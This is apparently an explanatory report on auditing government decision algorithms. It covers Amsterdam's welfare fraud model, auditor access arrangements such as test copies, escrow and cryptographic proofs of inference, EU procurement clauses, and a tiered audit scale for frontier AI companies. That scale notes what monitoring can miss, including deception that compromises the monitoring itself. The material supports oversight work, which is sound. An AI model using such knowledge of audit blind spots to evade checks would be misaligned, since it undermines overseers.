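Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a case in which openness was not enough to produce a fair system. The city was building a model to select welfare applications for investigation. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find more real problems and avoid bias. When journalists requested the code and documents in January 2023, the city supplied them immediately.

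Amsterdam had chosen a type of model that people can read, with only 15 inputs, none of which was sex, nationality or ethnic background. Even so, the original version treated people with and without Dutch citizenship differently:

| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among people who gave no reason for investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
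| Wrongly flagged, among everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged people without Dutch citizenship on the first three measures, but disadvantaged Dutch citizens on the last, since a larger share of the Dutch citizens it flagged had done nothing to warrant it. The city chose to equalise the second measure to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. This choice is defensible, and the city was unusual in being able to explain it.

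To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to Western nationals whose cases had merited investigation and to non-Western nationals whose cases had not, and less weight to everyone else. On the test data, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The gap between full-time parents and others widened, which the city had not tried to prevent.

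From June to August 2023, Amsterdam used the corrected model on all new applications. The bias reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more likely than men. Investigations increased but were barely more likely to find a problem than under the old process. Three months of applications may not include many wrongly flagged people in each group, so part of the reversal could be chance. The city shelved the pilot that November.

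Openness let outsiders follow the failure from the first version to the last, and other cities can learn from it before they spend years on the same idea. But the code, the documents and a readable model had been available for months without anyone predicting the reversal. The city discovered it by counting mistakes among real applicants, which it could have done without publishing anything.

The outsiders also had to trust the city's test results. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them totals for eight demographic characteristics. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers. However, when the city repeated parts of its own analysis, it could not fully reproduce its earlier results, and some figures differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain.

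### The cost of reading code now

Opponents of disclosure once had a good practical argument that hardly anyone could use what institutions released. Experts were scarce and took a long time to read a large program, and as Kroll and colleagues argued, even experts overlook serious errors. The argument mattered in October 2017, when New York's city council discussed a bill that would have made agencies publish the source code of their decision-making algorithms. Defence lawyers supported the bill, and the mayor's data and technology offices opposed it as drafted.

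The practical part of that argument has become much weaker because AI systems now review and rewrite very large programs. Reading a program is usually less work than rewriting it, so an audit office should be able to afford a full AI review of most eligibility programs.

Such a review needs more than the code, because whether a benefits rule is wrong depends on the law. An AI reviewer of FST would have needed the lab's published method to recognise that the 97% rule departed from it. The auditor therefore has to supply the statute or specification, ask for every point where the program departs from it, and confirm each reported difference by running a case. Running cases can take more work than reading the code. FST could not process many samples at once, so Matthews and colleagues had to write scripts to operate it. The lab had handed over its validation data on paper, and the defence team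 scanned and partly transcribed the pages. AI can probably speed up this work too, but only if the institution supplies a working program.

In New York, the main obstacle was access. The undisclosed function takes up less than two pages and, according to a comment at the top, removes data when the frequencies add up to more than 0.97. A competent programmer could have understood it in an afternoon, but defence teams spent five years trying to get permission to examine the code.

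Easier code review changes less for learned models. An AI system could go through Rotterdam's training code in minutes, list the roughly 20 variables about language, warn that they could stand in for ethnicity, and notice that nothing ever called the bias script. It could also write the tests that the journalists designed by hand, but it would need the trained model and realistic records to run them. It would also need the results of investigations, which Rotterdam never released, to find out who was wrongly accused. Amsterdam's model was readable from the start, but reading it could not show what it would do to the next three months of applicants.

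## Giving auditors limited access to code and models

A supplier that refuses to publish its code may still let an auditor read it, or run the program without reading it. Several arrangements give an auditor more access than only querying the system, without making the code public, and an institution can combine them.

| Arrangement | What the auditor learns | What stays hidden | Who would normally pay |
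|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection in a secure room | How the program calculates its results | The code, from everyone but the auditor | The institution pays the auditor; the supplier provides the room |
| Code held by a third party | Nothing until an agreed event, then how the deposited version works | Everything, until that event | The institution, through a yearly fee |
| Confidential expert | How the program works, with time to study it | Whatever the expert has promised not to reveal | Whoever appoints the expert |
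| Test copy on the institution's data | How the model treats real cases | The code and the weights | The institution |
| Cryptographic proof | Whether a particular model produced a given output | The weights, in some systems | The supplier, in computing time |

### Reading code without publishing it

For an inspection in a secure room, the supplier loads the agreed version onto a computer with no outside connection. The auditor compares that version's fingerprint with the one in the institution's log, reads the code, runs test cases and takes notes. Before the notes leave the room, someone checks them for trade secrets. If the supplier does this check, the contract should let it remove copied code but not criticism, and should name a person to settle disputes.

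Companies planning a merger already do something similar. Brundage and colleagues describe "clean rooms" for studying another company's sensitive information, and "clean teams" whose members stay out of decisions where that information would create a conflict of interest. They add that the audited company should not be able to watch the tests, which is hard to guarantee in the supplier's own building. The room also needs an AI code reviewer that runs on the isolated computer, because otherwise the auditor would have to read a large program by eye.

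Software can provide some of the protection of a secure room. According to Brundage and colleagues, OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The trial used secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip that hide data from whoever operates the computer, so that each side could keep its secrets from the other. So far it has covered only small systems that were not in real use.

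Third-party custody, or escrow, starts years before an audit. The supplier deposits every release with an independent custodian, including the weights, the settings and the instructions for building the program. The custodian should build and run each deposit, because otherwise nobody will discover a missing file until an auditor needs it. The contract specifies which events oblige the custodian to hand over the deposit and who receives it.

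Buyers have traditionally used escrow in case a supplier goes bankrupt. An auditor needs other triggers for releasing the code, and they should be clear. The meaning of "serious malfunction" could be disputed for months, whereas "more than one in 100 replayed cases gives a different result" is easy to check. Having a custodian hold the code would have helped with France's family-benefits score, where the version in use until 2025 was the one outsiders couldn't get. But none of the outsiders who obtained code in New York, Rotterdam or Rome got it from a custodian, so the value of this arrangement for audits is mostly untested.

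A confidential expert usually gets more time with the code. A court, regulator or institution appoints the expert, who signs a confidentiality agreement, studies the program and writes a full report for the appointing body and a shorter one for the public. But confidentiality can hide a fault from other people it affects. In New York, one defence team obtained the code for a lab's DNA software well before it was unsealed, although the lab had used the software in many other people's cases. The agreement should allow an expert who finds a fault that affects other people to report it to a regulator straight away.

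### Running a copy on real cases

The supplier provides a test copy by installing the compiled program and its weights on a computer that the institution controls. The auditor checks that the copy matches the live version, runs stored cases through it, then changes one fact at a time and runs them again. The personal data stay within the institution, and the auditor never sees the code. Rotterdam could have let the journalists use such a copy instead of releasing its model.

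The National Physical Laboratory's test of the British police's face recognition program came close to this, because it searched real custody photographs. Amsterdam ran the journalists' tests itself, which protected privacy but required the journalists to trust the official running them. It would be better for the auditor to sit beside the official and choose the cases on the day of the test.

For learned models, a test copy is probably the most useful of these arrangements. Auditors can use it to answer questions about groups of real people that they could not answer by reading the code, and it costs little if the contract already provides for it. Its main weakness is that the supplier might use a different model for real decisions.

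### Proving which model gave an answer

Cryptographic proofs address that weakness. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a provider can commit to a model and then prove that each reply came from it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The supplier computes a short fingerprint of the model's weights and gives it to the audit office. This is the commitment. If the weights are secret, the supplier mixes in a random number so that nobody can confirm a guess about them.
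2. The model receives a case and returns a score or a reply.
3. The supplier's computer expresses the whole calculation as equations that hold only if every step is right, and produces a proof that they hold for the committed weights.
4. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment, the input and the output, without needing the weights.

The auditor doesn't have to check each equation separately. The proof combines them into polynomials, and two different polynomials of degree d or less can agree at no more than d points. If a random draw from N values decides where to compare them, then:

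chance that a false calculation passes ≤ d / N

With d = 1,000 and N = 2¹²⁴, that chance is less than one in 10³⁴. A complete system combines many such checks. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, calculates an error of 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹, for one that draws from a set of that size.

Proofs for language models used to be far too slow for routine use. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkGPT, took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens (word fragments), about 1,560 times as long as the same machine took to generate them. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that another system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters.

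The newest systems are much cheaper. Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model, and one processor core could check the proof in 19 seconds. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation itself and costs 6.4 cents for a request of that length. A city that made 40,000 such requests a year would pay about $2,560 for the proofs. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that Anthropic's system, FlashProve, works with a 400-billion-parameter model and has an overhead of 70 to 95 times.

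Sable does not hide the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a secret model, and this city would reach that number in six months. The system is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public. But an auditor with public weights and a powerful enough computer could rerun the calculation with a small fraction of the computation needed to prove it. Sable also needs a special version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers. In one test, this version's next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. The city would have to use this version for real cases, and could not assume that earlier tests of the original still applied.

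FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only one token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. Solberg points out that if someone cuts a reply short, what remains still passes as a valid reply. "You can appeal within 14 days" could become "You can appeal", and the proof would still be valid. For someone using a benefits assistant, the missing deadline could matter more than which model wrote the reply.

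A lighter method in *Towards Verifiable AI* commits to the model's intermediate values and then reveals a few of them for checking. This takes milliseconds, but it relies on a weaker assumption, roughly that different models produce distinguishable intermediate values. It also reveals some of the weights.

Fraud scores more often come from decision trees, which are smaller. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a supplier can commit to the training data and the finished trees, then prove that the stated training method produces those trees from those data, without revealing either. For 100 trees and about 30,000 credit records, this took 22 minutes on a fast local network and 38 minutes on a slower connection, with 61 gigabytes of traffic. The time grows in proportion to the number of trees, so 500 trees of the same depth would take just under two hours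 on the fast network. The auditor's computer has to take part throughout, and the proof convinces only that auditor, so a second auditor would need a new run.

Such a proof would detect whether a supplier had altered the trees by hand or secretly left out part of the committed data. Because it establishes only that the supplier followed the method, it would miss problems with the data themselves, such as Rotterdam's shortage of young people in the training data. A proof of one output also does not establish that the model is fair, that the claimant's income was correct, or that the official had a lawful reason to use the score.

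These proofs are most useful for connecting an audit to later decisions. An auditor could test a copy of the model, record its commitment, and then ask for proofs that the same weights produced a random sample of live scores. The auditor should choose the sample after the scores are logged, because a provider that could choose which decisions to prove might use the audited model for those and a cheaper one for the rest. No public body appears to have used such proofs for decisions about individuals yet. An institution that can keep a copy of the model and replay old cases has little need for them.

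### The contract comes first

Suppose a city signs a contract for a fraud model in 2027, the supplier retrains the model twice, and a claimant goes to court in 2030 over a score from 2028. An auditor's access to the 2028 model depends largely on the terms the city's buyers wrote into the contract in 2027, when nobody had complained and the supplier was still competing for the sale. If those terms don't provide for access, the city can only request it in 2030.

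The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) offer public buyers ready-made terms. The clauses are a voluntary working document and do not represent an official position of the Commission. Naves wrote an earlier draft, *Draft EU Clauses* (2023), by adapting older standard clauses. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* page also offers a commentary and a lighter version for AI that is not high-risk.

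The audit clause is fairly strong. The buyer may audit the supplier once per calendar year or in relation to a "substantial modification", and may hire an independent auditor. The supplier must provide information, make staff available for interviews and open its premises. It must also correct any breach within a reasonable period that the buyer sets. The buyer may publish the audit's conclusions.

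The buyer pays the auditor and also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs, but owes the supplier nothing if the audit finds that the supplier broke its obligations. The supplier cannot stop work over a dispute about the fee. This division is sensible, but a small town might still put off an audit because it expects to pay both the auditor and the supplier.

A planned retraining may not count as a substantial modification, because the definition excludes changes the supplier foresaw in its original conformity assessment. A city that used its yearly audit in January might therefore have to wait until the next year to investigate a complaint it received in March. It could still demand information showing that the supplier complies, since that right has no yearly limit. Adding "or after a credible complaint of unlawful treatment" to the audit clause would solve most of this problem.

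The contract template mentions source code only in an optional clause about explaining decisions to the people affected. A buyer who leaves that clause out could argue that the auditor's right to "all information required" includes code, but the supplier would reply that the drafters named code where they meant to include it. To avoid this dispute, the buyer should name code, weights and a test copy in the audit clause.

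The clauses go further than the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs. The supplier must keep the logs it controls for the whole contract and hand them over at the end, although the buyer's right to see them in real time is optional. However, the clauses do not require the supplier to keep past releases of the program, and it has to hand over only the most recent version of the datasets. In the example, the city would have the log of the 2028 score but perhaps not the model that produced it.

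Canada's federal rule has the opposite strengths. It requires departments to keep every released version, but its terms on software access do not cover logs. A city would do well to copy the European terms on logs and the Canadian terms on versions.

The European clauses can also cover programs outside the AI Act's definition of AI, if the buyer lists them in an annex. This matters most for hand-coded benefits software. But *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* criticises the 2025 update as minor and says the commentary gives little help with fitting the clauses into the rest of a contract. Fitting them in may be the hardest part for a town without a specialist lawyer.

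### Suppliers that refuse and buyers that cannot insist

Galdón-Clavell reports that the supplier of Barcelona's recruitment platform withheld both its ranking method and any internal fairness tests. Withholding the test results is harder to defend, because a summary of error rates by sex and age would give competitors very little useful information.

When a supplier refuses access, the institution should first offer an arrangement that reveals less, such as a test copy instead of the code. If the supplier rejects that too, the auditor should report which questions it could not answer and what evidence it would need to answer them. The institution then has to decide whether it can justify using the system without those answers. It probably can if the system sorts office mail, but if the system can cause people to lose their income, the institution should look for another supplier, as the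 reasoning in the Houston teachers' case suggests.

Small institutions often cannot credibly threaten to leave a vendor, but they can bargain together. If 25 towns split a $300,000 audit equally, each would pay $12,000. A joint contract could give all of them the same test copy, custodian and confidential expert.

Towns that share an audit would each still need some local checks, because small changes in settings can alter a system's behaviour. Brundage and colleagues therefore warn against treating a test of one configuration as evidence about another. Joint buying helps less with the largest AI providers, for whom even 25 towns are a minor customer. If such a provider won't accept the terms, a town may be better off with a model whose weights are public, because it can keep the exact version and let an auditor run it without asking permission.

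### Matching access to impact

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels for audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI. Each level specifies how much access auditors get and what the audit could still miss.

| Level | Access and duration | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions and some internal documents, for weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policies | Practice that differs from the documents; any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
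| 2, moderate | Partial access to internals, training and test records, and staff, for months | Careless safety work; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Full access to all models and continuous monitoring, for years | Most concealment; secret major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
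| 4, very high | Hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams, without a break | Deliberate deception, even about small hidden systems | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The costs are loose estimates. They expected level 2 to become practical in the first half of 2026 and thought levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if investment began soon.

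Governments should copy the column on what an audit can miss, so that readers know how far to rely on the findings. A public auditor might write, "In six weeks with a test copy, we found no gap above two percentage points between women and men, but we did not check whether officials follow the scores."

The rest of the scale fits government less well. Its higher levels mainly protect against a company that tries to deceive its auditors, and much of the harm in public systems has had simpler causes. In Michigan, redoing a few fraud cases by hand would have exposed the problem and cost far less than a level 1 audit. Continuous monitoring of the hardware would only have confirmed that the program was running as installed.

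Auditors also don't always learn more from deeper access, so a single scale of access doesn't suit every system. They may learn more from a week with the code than from months of queries when they audit a hand-coded benefits program, but not when they audit a learned model like Amsterdam's. A system's impact should therefore determine how certain the auditor has to be, and its type should determine which access the auditor needs to reach that certainty.

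With that change, graded access could work alongside impact levels like Canada's. At Level I, auditors would get at least documents and queries, and at Level II they would also get a test copy to run on real cases. At Level III, a confidential expert would also read the code that prepares the data and computes the score. At Level IV, the institution would also keep every past version for as long as people can appeal, and someone outside the institution would choose and pay the auditor. An auditor who found an unexplained result at any level could ask for the next level's access without waiting for the institution to reclassify the system.

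These would have to be minimums. Canada's peer reviewers should already receive source code at every level that requires a review, and taking it away at the lower levels would save very little. Access should also depend on a system's impact level before any deduction for safeguards.
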